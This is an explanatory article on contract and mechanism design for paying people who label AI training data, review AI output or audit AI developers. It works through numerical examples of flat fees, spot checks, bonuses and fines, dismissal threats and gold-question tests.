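# Payment schemes that make honest labelling and oversight of AI profitable

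## Why overseers' pay needs designing

Payment schemes for AI oversight tie what people earn for labelling training data, reviewing AI output or auditing AI systems to evidence of how well they did the work. They exist because the payer can seldom watch the work being done. The payer, called the *principal*, may be an AI developer, a company that uses AI, a regulator or anyone else who pays for labels, reviews or audits. The person who does the work is the *overseer*. Economists have studied the principal-agent problem in employment and insurance since the 1970s, and many of the tools for AI oversight come from that research.

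### Three jobs in an AI pipeline

In preference comparison, a labeller reads two answers from a language model to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect these picks in bulk. Some use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would favour, and then tune the language model to score well with it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Others tune the language model directly on the pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of human-labelled samples in the millions and says that developers often treat them as a gold standard. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in an excerpt on the site ConductAtlas, describes workers on outside data platforms who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

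A reviewer checks an AI system's output before anyone uses it. For example, a lawyer reads a contract drafted by AI, or a programmer reads generated code before it goes live. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes this arrangement in medicine, finance and law, where AI can now carry out the task but the human remains responsible for the result.

Auditors assess larger pieces of work than labellers do. Some check a model's written reasoning for steps that do not hold, while others examine a developer's claims about itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the second kind, outsiders with deep access to non-public information who verify a company's safety and security claims, including how it uses its models internally and makes safety decisions. A labeller may give hundreds of short verdicts in a week, whereas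 an auditor may give one long one, so payment methods that need many similar items will suit labelling better than auditing.

### Why a flat fee rewards haste

In all three jobs, the principal receives little besides a report. An approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the item or none. Employers can sometimes infer effort from results, but here the results come late or can't be traced to one person. A flawed output may do its damage months after a reviewer approved it. A training set mixes one labeller's choices with other people's work and machine-made data, so the developer cannot judge that labeller's diligence from the finished model.

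Preference data adds a further problem, because careful people disagree about which answer is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a labeller who gives each pair real attention with some probability and otherwise flips a coin, and they calculate how often this labeller would match an expert. If a careful labeller and the expert would each choose the first answer with probability 60%, a fully attentive labeller agrees with the expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a coin-flipper agrees 50% of the time. If both probabilities are 95%, the attentive labeller agrees about 90% of the time and the coin-flipper still agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four real datasets they examined, most pairs were close calls, and even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked labels per labeller to separate good work from bad with tolerable error. A company that can afford so many expert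 checks, they point out, could have the experts do the labelling, but would then have to work out who assesses the experts. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as an honour code supplemented by cumbersome expert checks.

The calculations from here on use one example. A reviewer sees AI outputs one at a time and approves or rejects each. *Careful work* means examining the output and reporting what one finds. It costs the reviewer 0.50 per output in time and attention (the cost c) and gives the right verdict 90% of the time (the accuracy a_h). Approving everything unread costs nothing and gives the right verdict 80% of the time (the accuracy a_0), because 80% of the outputs are fine.

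Suppose the principal pays a flat fee, w, of 0.60 per item. A careful reviewer keeps 0.10 after the cost of the work, while one who approves items without reading them keeps the full 0.60 and has time for more items. Raising the fee doesn't narrow this gap of 0.50 per item. At a fee of 2.00, the careful reviewer keeps 1.50 and the other keeps 2.00.

The ten-point gap in accuracy understates the principal's loss from blanket approval. Out of 100 items, blanket approval lets all 20 flawed outputs through. If a careful reviewer errs at the same rate on good and bad items, careful work lets 2 through and wrongly rejects 8 good ones. Blanket approval therefore releases ten times as many flawed outputs, yet a scheme that counts correct verdicts scores it 80 against 90 for careful work.

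The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on the contract theory of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström compares the trade-off to insurance. A fixed salary protects a worker from bad luck much as full insurance protects a driver, but full insurance also gives the driver less reason to take care. The problem arises when the parties' interests differ and the principal cannot observe behaviour well. If either condition were absent, a fixed salary would be the sensible contract.

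Fixed pay has some merit even where both are present. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong performance pay draws effort towards those parts, so weak incentives may serve the employer better. This argument supports a salary for an auditor's open-ended investigation more than it supports a fee per item, which already ties pay to the number of items. A contract also cannot supply skill or rest, and Liu, Wang and colleagues name lack of expertise and exhaustion among the causes of poor labels.

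Ordinary self-interest can lead reviewers to neglect checking, even if they aren't lazy or biased. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker decides how much effort to put into verifying an AI's output by weighing that effort against the worker's own gains and losses. The benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI was wrong, so the worker has less reason to check a more reliable AI. In their illustrative example, the employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, while the worker gains 8 and loses 6, so the worker stops checking sooner than the employer would like. The model also has sharp thresholds, where a slight difference in skill at spotting errors separates a worker who verifies the AI's output from one who passes it on unread. These results come from a model, and its payoffs are chosen numbers.

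### Ways of departing from honest work

Guessing and rubber-stamping are both *uninformed strategies*, which *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) defines as strategies that require no effort and do not depend on what the overseer observes. In the running example, a coin-flipper is right 50% of the time, someone who approves 80% of items at random is right 68% of the time, and someone who approves everything is right 80% of the time. Rubber-stamping is the best effortless strategy whenever most items are fine, so a payment scheme for reviewers has to make honest review more profitable than rubber-stamping.

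Copying an AI's answer also saves effort, but the answers may be good. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that came from language models. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed cases. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, and they conclude that reliable detection is not yet feasible. These findings concern free text, whereas a click on "approve" has no writing style to examine. A reviewer who copies from a model with 88% accuracy would look nearly as good as a careful one, but the principal would lose an independent check. If the reviewer's model has the same blind spots as the model under review, the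 human check won't catch the errors those blind spots cause.

Other overseers do the work and then misreport it. A labeller may slant reports to pull the result towards a personal preference. Labellers in a 2024 model by Hao and Duan misstate their preferences to do this, and Liu, Wang and colleagues contrast them with the labellers in their own model, who try to save effort. A *malicious overseer* gains some amount g from a false report, through a bribe or a goal of their own. Auditors are the obvious case, since the company they examine may also pay them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, concludes from the collapse of Enron that "financial dependence undermines oversight" and proposes a common fund to pay for assessments.

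One scheme rarely stops all of these, because the temptations differ in size. An overseer who skips the work saves at most c, here 0.50 per item, and a modest expected loss of pay can cancel that. A slanter has already done the work of looking, so the principal has to make honesty worth more than the slant. For a malicious overseer, the expected loss must exceed g, which has no fixed relation to the cost of the work. For example, a bribe of 500 for one false report is a thousand times what skipping an item saves.

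Some kinds of bad overseer are also easier to catch than others. Questions with known answers quickly expose someone who answers at random. They expose someone who approves everything only if some of the test items contain flaws, and someone who copies a model's answers only where the model is wrong. A malicious overseer can answer honestly whenever they recognise a test, then lie on the one item that matters. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan therefore treat effort and truthfulness as separate parts of a labeller's strategy. They propose a scheme meant to secure both and hope to prove that it does, but have not yet done so.

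### The two conditions on pay

The *participation condition* requires careful work to pay at least its cost plus what the overseer could earn elsewhere. If careful work costs a reviewer 0.50 per item, and the reviewer could earn 0.20 in the same time at another job, it must pay at least 0.70 per item on average. *Incentive compatibility* requires honest, careful work to pay at least as much, after costs, as any other strategy the overseer could use. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972 for people with private information. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Roger Myerson later extended the central result of mechanism design to people whose actions nobody can observe, which is the overseer's case.

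A scheme can meet one condition and fail the other. A flat fee of 0.70 satisfies the participation condition but fails incentive compatibility, because blanket approval earns 0.50 more than careful work. A contract with heavy fines might make careful work the best available strategy but pay too little for anyone to take the job. Designers try to satisfy both conditions by making part of the pay depend on whether verdicts turn out to be right. They can check incentive compatibility only against the strategies they thought of, so a scheme that makes guessing unprofitable may fail once overseers can paste the item into a chatbot.

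### Honesty whatever others do, and honesty if others are honest

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best whatever other people do, such as locking your front door. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each person does best given what the others do, as when everyone drives on the left. Hurwicz's original definition required truthfulness to be a dominant strategy. Later theorists often settled for an equilibrium because the conditions are easier to satisfy, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that several equilibria may exist and people may end up in a bad one.

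A principal could pay two reviewers whenever their verdicts on an item agree. In the running example, if careful reviewers err independently and equally often on good and bad items, two of them agree 82% of the time. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with a careful colleague 74% of the time. Care therefore raises the chance of payment when the colleague is careful, and a large enough payment makes it worth the 0.50 it costs. But two reviewers who both approve everything always agree, and they avoid that cost. Honest work and rubber-stamping are therefore both equilibria, and both reviewers earn more by rubber-stamping.

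Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, examine this weakness in the case of students who grade each other's essays. Graders can judge length, formatting and grammar at a glance, and if they all go by those features, they will agree without having read the argument. The paper proves that if overseers share such low-effort cues, no scheme that computes pay from their reports alone, without prior knowledge of how their information is distributed, can guarantee that the honest equilibrium is the best one for everybody. The principal can instead compare some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pay a constant amount for the rest. Each grader's pay then no longer depends on what the other graders do, and honesty can be a dominant strategy if the trusted reports are informative and the reward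 is large enough. For a difficult audit, however, there may be nobody to produce the trusted reports.

### Risk, and what a principal can take back

Calculations of expected pay usually assume *risk-neutrality*, meaning that a person cares only about the average amount and not about how much it varies. Many people pay 60 a year to insure a phone against losses that average 40 a year, which a risk-neutral person would not do. Similarly, a one-in-ten chance of a bonus of 10 is worth 1 to a risk-neutral reviewer, but probably less to a reviewer with rent due soon.

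Gao and colleagues assume that graders are risk-neutral. Liu, Cai and colleagues assume they are risk-averse, partly on empirical grounds and partly because the design problem would otherwise be nearly trivial. A risk-neutral worker would not mind having a large sum depend on one item, so checking one item would be enough. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for schemes that work without an assumption about attitudes to risk. They require honesty to give at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given level of pay, so that it is the right choice for anyone who prefers more money to less. They report that no existing scheme that pays by comparison with peers naturally meets this criterion without strong assumptions.

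*Limited liability* is the limit on what a principal can take from an overseer. A courier who loses a parcel worth 2,000 on a delivery that pays 5 may forfeit the 5 and perhaps the job, but the sender will not recover the 2,000. Crowdworkers also have little at risk beyond withheld pay, so a large fine in a payment formula may be impossible to collect. The principal can instead offer bonuses, which cost more, or demand a deposit before the work starts, which keeps out honest overseers who have no savings.

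## When honest work pays: the expected-value conditions

A principal who wants pay to depend on accuracy has to find out, at least some of the time, whether a report was right. Suppose the principal compares a random share d of the items with a more reliable answer, such as an expert's verdict, and the overseer can't tell which items these will be. The overseer receives a flat fee w for every item. On a checked item, a right report also earns a bonus B and a wrong one costs a fine F. An overseer who is right with probability a, and who spends c on each item, expects to gain

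U = w + d[aB − (1 − a)F] − c

per item. The bracket holds the average result of one check, and d scales it down because most items never go through one. For now, assume that checks are always right and that the overseer cares only about average pay.

Small bonuses and fines do little when checks are rare. In the running example, suppose the principal checks one item in ten, pays a flat fee of 0.60, and sets both the bonus and the fine at 5. A careful reviewer expects 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5) − 0.50 = 0.50 per item. A reviewer who approves everything unread expects 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5) = 0.90. The bonus and fine reduce the advantage of rubber-stamping over careful work only from 0.50 per item, under the flat fee alone, to 0.40.

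### Three conditions

Careful work, with accuracy a_h, and the uninformed strategy, with accuracy a_0, receive the same flat fee, so w drops out of the comparison. Careful work pays at least as much when

d(a_h − a_0)(B + F) ≥ c.

On a checked item, turning a wrong report into a right one gains the bonus B and avoids the fine F, so it is worth B + F, the *spread*. Care does this on a share a_h − a_0 of items, and the principal notices on a share d of those. In the example, d(a_h − a_0) is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the spread must be at least 50, which is a hundred times the cost of taking care.

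With u for what the overseer could earn elsewhere, the participation condition becomes

w + d[a_h B − (1 − a_h)F] − c ≥ u.

A principal may also want the uninformed strategy to lose money:

w + d[a_0 B − (1 − a_0)F] < 0.

This matters because some people find careful reading more tiring than others do. At a spread of 60, care adds 0.60 per item to the pay of anyone with the accuracies in the example. Someone who would need 0.80 per item to make up for the effort will therefore rubber-stamp as long as it brings in any money, and has a reason to stay away only if rubber-stamping carries an expected loss.

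### The spread and the level of pay

Since aB − (1 − a)F equals a(B + F) − F, the expected gain can also take the form

U = (w − dF) + da(B + F) − c.

The first bracket doesn't depend on accuracy, so changing it changes the profit from every strategy by the same amount. It determines who gains from taking the job but doesn't affect whether they take care, because the profit from taking care depends on the spread.

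With B = F = 30, the spread is 60, which is enough to make careful work pay better than rubber-stamping. A careful reviewer then earns an average of 2.40 per item from checks, or 1.90 after the cost of the work, while a rubber-stamper earns 1.80. Careful work is profitable if the flat fee is above −1.90, and rubber-stamping loses money if the fee is below −1.80. To meet both conditions, the fee must be between −1.90 and −1.80, which means that reviewers pay to take part. For a batch of 100 items, a reviewer would pay about 185 at the start.

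The principal can avoid a negative fee by dropping the bonus and raising the fine to 60. A flat fee between 1.10 and 1.20 then separates the two reviewers. But the principal can't collect 60 from someone who earns 1.15 an item unless that person has left a deposit, so both schemes require the reviewer to put some of their own money at risk.

The window is also only 0.10 wide, because care adds 0.60 to expected pay and costs 0.50. If careful reviewers could earn 0.20 elsewhere, the spread would have to exceed 70 before any fee could both attract them and make rubber-stamping unprofitable. Actual earnings also depend heavily on luck. With B = F = 30 and a fee of −1.85, a careful reviewer expects to make 5 on 100 items and a rubber-stamper expects to lose 5, but the standard deviation of either total is above 90. It would take more than 100,000 items for the careful reviewer's expected profit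 to reach twice its standard deviation. A spread of 200 widens the window to 1.50 and reduces the number of items needed to about 7,000.

### The surplus when nobody can lose money

If the principal can neither impose fines nor charge for entry, as is usual with crowdworkers, the whole spread must come from the bonus. With B = 50 and no flat fee, a careful reviewer earns an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.50 per item, for effort that costs 0.50.

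The remaining 4.00 is what a rubber-stamper would earn, since 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 is also 4.00. Approving everything wins the bonus on four checked items out of five, and the principal has no way to take anything back for the fifth. A careful reviewer has to earn at least that much plus the cost of the work. In general, the lowest expected pay that secures care is

a_h c / (a_h − a_0),

and the surplus over the cost of effort is a_0 c / (a_h − a_0).

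The check rate does not appear in either expression. If the principal checks half as often, the bonus has to double to keep care worthwhile, so the reviewer's expected pay stays the same. The surplus depends on how well the reviewer can do without looking at the work. If approving everything were right only 50% of the time, the lowest expected pay would be about 1.13 instead of 4.50.

The check rate drops out only if unchecked items earn nothing. Many employers would more naturally pay a fee for every item and withhold it when a check finds an error. A reviewer can then lose at most the fee, so the fee has to be as large as the spread, and the principal pays it on nearly every item.

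| Check rate | Spread needed | Expected pay if only checked, correct items earn money | Expected pay if every item earns the fee unless a check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item | 5 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 in 10 | 50 | 4.50 | 49.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 4.50 | 499.50 |

*Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) analyses a case close to AI labelling, in which a website hires people online to screen images for obscenity. Looking at an image costs a worker $0.02 and always gives the right answer, and 5% of the images are objectionable. The website has no answers of its own, so it sometimes gives the same image to a second worker and compares the two reports. If it could impose unlimited fines, it could pay each worker $0.02 and almost never hire the second one. At one comparison per hundred images, a worker who disagreed with the second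 would owe about $40. Without fines, the website must pay each worker at least $0.40 per image, twenty times the cost of looking, which matches the formula above: 0.02 / (1 − 0.95). With two workers per image, the website pays $0.80 per image.

They also find a cheaper arrangement, in which a worker labels ten images and is paid only if all ten pass. Someone who always guesses "acceptable" has a 95% chance of being right about one image, but only about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of being right about all ten. This makes guessing much less attractive and lowers the cost to about $0.05 per image. That figure assumes the website pays nothing for work it doesn't check, which Bohren and Kravitz consider implausible because the website would then profit from not checking. If the website must also pay for unchecked work, the cost is just under $0.10.

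Batches help less when careful people make mistakes. If the reviewer in the running example were paid only when all ten verdicts in a fully checked batch were right, the expected pay needed would fall from 4.50 to about 0.72 per item. However, a careful reviewer gets all ten right only 35% of the time and would earn nothing for the other batches.

Large all-or-nothing payments may not be best when overseers can choose how careful to be. Liu, Wang and colleagues model risk-averse labellers who can choose any level of quality. They compare a single bonus for passing a test on n checked items with pay that rises linearly with the share of items passed. Under both contracts, the company's result approaches what it could achieve by observing quality directly as n grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n with linear pay, but only 1/√(n log n) with the single bonus. Four times as many checks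 would thus cut the shortfall to about a quarter with linear pay and to slightly under half with the bonus. The bonus does worse because it rewards extra care strongly only near the pass mark. Earlier work found the single bonus to be the best contract, but allowed labellers only a fixed set of effort levels, so the answer depends on how one models effort.

### Schemes with no flat fee

Some schemes pay only by result. A right report earns R, and a wrong one incurs a penalty P with probability p. If a report is right with probability a and costs c to produce, the expected gain is aR − (1 − a)pP − c. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose paying auditors of AI reasoning this way. The scheme requires a verdict on every report, for example from a vote among auditors.

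If the stakes are large enough for effort cost to be a minor item, careful work is profitable when a_h R exceeds (1 − a_h)pP, and the uninformed strategy loses money when a_0 R falls short of (1 − a_0)pP. Together these require

(1 − a_h)/a_h < R/(pP) < (1 − a_0)/a_0.

The ratio in the middle is the reward for a right report divided by the expected penalty for a wrong one. In the running example it must lie between 0.11 and 0.25. Even careful reviewers lose money if the ratio is below that range, and reviewers who approve everything without checking make money if it is above.

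Even with the right ratio, careful review pays only if the amounts are large enough to cover the cost of effort. A reward of 1 and an expected penalty of 5 give a ratio of 0.20, which is inside the range, but a careful reviewer earns 0.40 per item and spends 0.50 on effort. Doubling both amounts leaves the ratio unchanged and gives the careful reviewer a profit of 0.30 per item, while a rubber-stamper loses 0.40.

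There is room between the two limits only if a_h is greater than a_0. This condition easily fails when reviewers check an AI that is usually right. If 95% of the outputs were fine, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 95% of the time, while the careful reviewer in the example would still be right 90% of the time. No bonus or fine based on whether verdicts on ordinary items are correct could then make careful review more profitable, because it would lower the reviewer's score even though it caught most of the flaws.

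### Overseers who gain from a false report

A malicious overseer who knows the right verdict and reports the opposite turns a certain success into a certain failure. If the principal checks that item, the overseer misses the bonus and pays the fine. Honesty therefore pays when

d(B + F) > g,

where g is the gain from the lie. The accuracy gap a_h − a_0 has gone from the formula. Carelessness produces a wrong report only some of the time, but a deliberate lie produces one every time, so a given spread deters lies more strongly than it deters laziness. The spread of 50 that just secures care at a check rate of 0.1 also deters any lie worth less than 5, ten times the effort cost.

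The spread would have to exceed 5,000 to outweigh a bribe of 500 at the same check rate. If the principal always checked the items on which a bribe was likely, a spread just over 500 would be enough. An overseer who is unsure of the right verdict also expects to lose less by reversing the report. For someone who is 90% confident, reversing it cuts the chance of being right from 90% to 10%, so the expected loss is only 0.8 × d(B + F).

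### Checks that make mistakes

Experts and answer keys are sometimes wrong. Suppose a check misjudges a report with probability η, whether the report was right or wrong. An overseer with accuracy a then passes a check with probability a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η, which simplifies to η + a(1 − 2η). The difference between a careful and an uninformed overseer shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, and the condition for care becomes

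d(1 − 2η)(a_h − a_0)(B + F) ≥ c.

The same factor multiplies the spread in the malicious overseer's condition. If checks are wrong 10% of the time, the spread in the running example must rise from 50 to 62.5. At 25% it must reach 100, and at 50% a check is no more informative than a coin toss, so no spread is large enough.

The law-enforcement literature has an equivalent result. In the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) allow a court to acquit a guilty person or convict an innocent one, each with its own probability. Both errors weaken deterrence, because a mistaken acquittal lowers the expected cost of breaking the law and a mistaken conviction makes obeying it less worthwhile. In their model, a person breaks the law if the gain exceeds the expected fine multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error probabilities. If both probabilities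 equal η, the multiplier is 1 − 2η.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken penalties also discourage people from taking part in a worthwhile activity at all. This makes the participation condition harder to satisfy for overseers. With B = F = 30 and checks that err 10% of the time, a careful reviewer's average net earnings from checks fall from 2.40 to 1.92 per item, and the flat fee has to make up the difference. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) argue that the two kinds of error are no longer equivalent for deterrence when people dislike risk.

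The factor 1 − 2η also depends on checks erring as often on good items as on bad ones, but a hurried expert is more likely to miss a flaw than to invent one. Suppose the expert misses half of the flawed outputs, independently of the reviewer, and never faults a good one. Out of 100 items, rubber-stamping would appear right on 90: the 80 good outputs and the 10 flawed ones the expert missed. Careful work would appear right on only 82, because the expert would mark many of the reviewer's correct rejections as errors. In this example, rubber-stamping scores better than care once the expert misses more than about 28% of the flaws, and raising the spread would then increase the incentive to rubber-stamp.

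### Fewer checks and larger penalties

In all these conditions, the check rate and the spread are multiplied together. A principal can therefore check a tenth as often and multiply the spread by ten without changing the overseer's incentive to take care. Checks take expert time, whereas writing a larger fine into a contract costs nothing. If each check costs 5, cutting the check rate from one item in ten to one in a hundred saves 0.45 per item.

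In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) reasons that if offenders care only about the expected punishment, society does best to push the probability of conviction towards zero and raise the fine to match. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* credits James Mirrlees with a similar result for employment in 1974 and calls it the "burn them in oil" solution. But Bohren and Kravitz note that in practice firms spend considerable sums on monitoring and are unable or unwilling to impose very harsh punishments.

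One reason is limited liability. The spread can't exceed the most an overseer can win plus the most they can lose, so once it reaches that limit, the principal can strengthen the incentive only by checking more often. If the bonus is 10 and the overseer has left a deposit of 20, the spread is 30, and the check rate in the running example can't go below one item in six.

In Becker's model, people who dislike risk respond more to a harsher penalty than to a proportionate rise in the chance of conviction, which seems to strengthen the case for rare, severe penalties. But Polinsky and Shavell count the burden of risk as a harm, and so find that the best fine for risk-averse people may be well below the maximum.

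Their reasoning seems to fit overseers better, since careful ones also make mistakes and the principal has to attract them. A careful reviewer expects 450 from 100 items whether the bonus is 50 with one item in ten checked or 500 with one in a hundred checked. The chance of receiving nothing for those items is below 1 in 10,000 under the first scheme and about 40% under the second. Few people would accept the second without a premium, and if checks become rare enough, that premium exceeds what the principal saves on them.

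Severe penalties can also be less effective because people hesitate to apply them. Becker raises the possibility that juries are reluctant to convict when the punishment is harsh. A manager might hesitate to take 500 from a reviewer over one debatable verdict, and a fine that the manager waives half the time counts half as much in the formula.

If every error carries the maximum penalty, the worst errors can't be penalized more heavily than the rest. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this problem in terms of *marginal deterrence*, the use of heavier sanctions to steer people away from more harmful acts. An overseer who loses the same amount for missing a formatting error as for passing dangerous medical advice has no financial reason to look harder for the dangerous advice. To create that reason, the principal has to keep the penalty for small errors below the maximum, which may leave it too weak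 to prevent them.

Polinsky and Shavell also distinguish sanctions for a risky act from sanctions for the harm that follows. Sanctions for the act can be smaller, which helps when people have little money to lose. For a reviewer, the act might be approving a contract without opening the file. Logs would show this for every item, and a modest fine could deter it. But opening a file takes much less effort than reading it, so reviewers facing this kind of penalty may open files without reading them.

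### Future earnings as a penalty

An overseer with no savings may still have a job worth keeping. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, model workers who can either make an effort or shirk, and who lose their jobs if the employer catches them shirking. Workers choose effort if

q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e,

where q is the chance of detection per unit of time, e is the cost of effort, and V_E and V_U are the values of having the job and of being unemployed. Losing the job plays the part of the fine. If a dismissed worker could walk straight into an equally good job, V_E and V_U would be equal, the penalty would be zero and everyone would shirk. Employers therefore pay more than the going rate. When all of them do so, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment is what makes dismissal costly.

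The same reasoning applies to the reviewer in the running example. Suppose the flat fee is 1.00, the principal checks one item in ten and ends the contract after the first error it finds, and the reviewer has no other source of income. A careful reviewer has a 1% chance of dismissal per item, lasts 100 items on average and keeps 0.50 on each, for a total of 50. A rubber-stamper has a 2% chance, lasts 50 items on average and keeps 1.00 on each, also for a total of 50. Any fee above 1.00 therefore makes careful review pay better. This is far below the 4.50 that a bonus alone would require, because the threat of dismissal means one error puts the earnings from many later items at risk.

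The saving depends on the job lasting. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the wage needed to prevent shirking rises with the chance that the job will end for other reasons. If the reviewer's project has a 1% chance of ending after each item, the fee has to rise to about 1.50. If one item in a hundred were checked, it would have to be about 6, because the project would probably end before a check caught a rubber-stamper. Labelling projects are often short, and Bohren and Kravitz observe that reputation has little effect in markets where firms hire strangers for single tasks.

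Dismissal also has no effect on someone who can return under another name. In the example, each new account would earn a rubber-stamper another 50 on average, so careless reviewing can remain profitable even when the threat of dismissal makes careful reviewing more profitable. Dismissal removes good reviewers too, because even a careful reviewer will eventually make an honest mistake on a checked item. A principal could tolerate a few errors before ending a contract, but this would also let rubber-stampers stay longer.

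In principle, an entry fee could recover the extra pay. *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), an online summary of a paper by Becker and George Stigler, describes a government that pays officials enough to deter bribes and recovers the cost through entrance fees. Economists have similarly argued, against Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, that employers would not need to overpay workers who posted a bond when taking a job. But *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* observes that explicit up-front bonds are rare.

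Shapiro and Stiglitz give two reasons why employers may not use bonds to deter shirking. Workers may not have the money to post one, and an employer who holds a bond can profit by falsely claiming that the worker shirked. Outsiders can seldom observe effort well enough to settle such disputes. Pay that rises with seniority has the same weakness because it works like a bond that is repaid later, so the employer gains by dismissing people just before their higher pay begins. Concern for reputation only partly deters this cheating, because applicants may not know an employer's record and cannot tell which past dismissals were fair. A principal who holds reviewers' deposits and also decides which verdicts were wrong has the same incentive to call correct verdicts wrong.

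## Checking a sample with known answers

*Gold questions* are items whose right answers the principal already knows. The principal prepares them, often with help from experts, and places a few, unmarked, at random positions among the ordinary items in each overseer's batch. The principal then scores only the answers to the gold questions and bases the overseer's pay on that score, using a rule announced at the start.

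The random expert checks in the previous section were *spot checks* on finished work. Spot checks take fresh expert time for every overseer, whereas one gold question can be reused for hundreds of people. But overseers can't recognise a spot-checked item while working on it, because the principal hasn't chosen it yet. Payments are calculated the same way for both methods, as long as overseers can't tell which items affect their pay.

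### A pass mark and a bonus

Suppose a labeller receives 100 pairs of AI answers, ten of which are gold questions with a clear right answer. A careful labeller picks the right answer 90% of the time, at a cost of 0.50 per pair, while one who flips a coin is right 50% of the time at no cost. The principal pays a bonus for at least 8 right answers out of 10, so the careful labeller gets it with probability 0.93 and the coin-flipper with probability 0.055. Being careful costs the labeller 50 for the batch and raises the chance of the bonus by 0.875, so it is worth doing if the bonus is above about 57 (50 / 0.875).

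At that bonus, a careful labeller expects to earn about 53, only slightly more than the effort costs. If the principal instead paid separately for each right answer on a gold question, the formula for the lowest expected pay that makes the labeller take care gives 112.50 for the batch. The principal saves money by judging several answers together, as with Bohren and Kravitz's batches of ten images.

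These figures hold only if the lazy labeller flips a coin for each answer. In the reviewer example, 80% of outputs are fine. If eight of the ten gold outputs are also fine, a reviewer who approves everything scores exactly 8 and always gets the bonus, while a careful reviewer misses it 7% of the time, so no bonus can make care worthwhile under that rule.

### Effort between the extremes

A labeller can also examine some pairs and guess on the rest. With a bonus of 60, the labeller above does best by guessing on four or five of the 100 pairs, because the effort saved is worth more than the expected bonus lost by slightly lowering the chance of passing.

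More gold questions make this worse if the pass mark stays at 80%. In a batch of 1,000 pairs with 100 gold questions, a pass mark of 80 and a bonus of 600, a labeller who examines every pair passes 99.9% of the time and keeps about 99 after the cost of effort. One who guesses on 9% of the pairs passes 97% of the time and keeps about 129. As the number of gold questions grows, the most profitable share of guesses approaches 25%, which gives the labeller an accuracy of exactly 80%.

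Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse this behaviour in a principal-agent model. The company announces a contract with a base salary and a bonus. The labeller then chooses a continuous level of effort θ, weighing the value of the expected pay against the burden of the effort. The company can't see θ, so it estimates θ from the answers to n gold questions, taking the value that makes those answers most probable. It pays the bonus W if the estimate clears a pass mark τ. The labeller dislikes risk, and each extra unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the one before. The benchmark is a company that can set θ directly and only has to make the job worth taking.

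The reasoning is easiest to follow when each gold answer receives a quality score that varies around θ along a normal curve with variance 1. A little extra effort then raises the expected bonus at the rate

W√n φ(x), where x = √n(θ − τ)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This rate is high close to the pass mark and almost zero far above it. The labeller adds effort until the rate has fallen to the cost of a little more effort, k, which means that φ(x) = k/(W√n). As n grows, φ(x) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so x grows only about as fast as √(log n). The labeller's effort therefore settles ever closer to the pass mark, at a distance of about √(log n / n). The chance of missing the bonus is roughly φ(x)/x, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

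A labeller can adjust their effort in response to the test, unlike the subject of an ordinary hypothesis test. If a labeller's effort stayed a fixed distance above the pass mark, the chance of failing would fall exponentially with n, the number of gold questions. In the coin-flip example, a labeller who examines every pair fails 7% of the time with 10 gold questions and 0.08% of the time with 100. A labeller who adjusts effort to the test fails about 10% of the time with 10 and still about 3% with 100.

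A company that wants a particular level of effort must move the pass mark up towards that level as it adds gold questions. Some people who work as hard as the company wants will then miss the bonus by bad luck. Because workers dislike this risk, the company has to pay them more to accept the job. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that a suitable pass mark keeps the variance of the test result within Θ(1/√(n log n)), and that in some cases no other pass-or-fail rule improves on that rate.

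Linear pay does better, with a shortfall of order 1/n, and *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can beat that rate when labellers choose effort from a continuous range. Unlike linear pay, though, the pass mark guarantees the company a minimum level of effort from a labeller.

### Choosing the questions

The model assumes that a labeller behaves the same way on gold questions, whose answers are already known, as on the rest of the batch, and that a right answer indicates effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria from these assumptions. Gold questions should have highly certain answers, because when opinion is evenly split, a thoughtful labeller's answers look the same as random guesses. They should also have the same format as the ordinary questions, or labellers will recognise them and make an effort only on those. The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred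 gold questions, since a small set is easier to attack.

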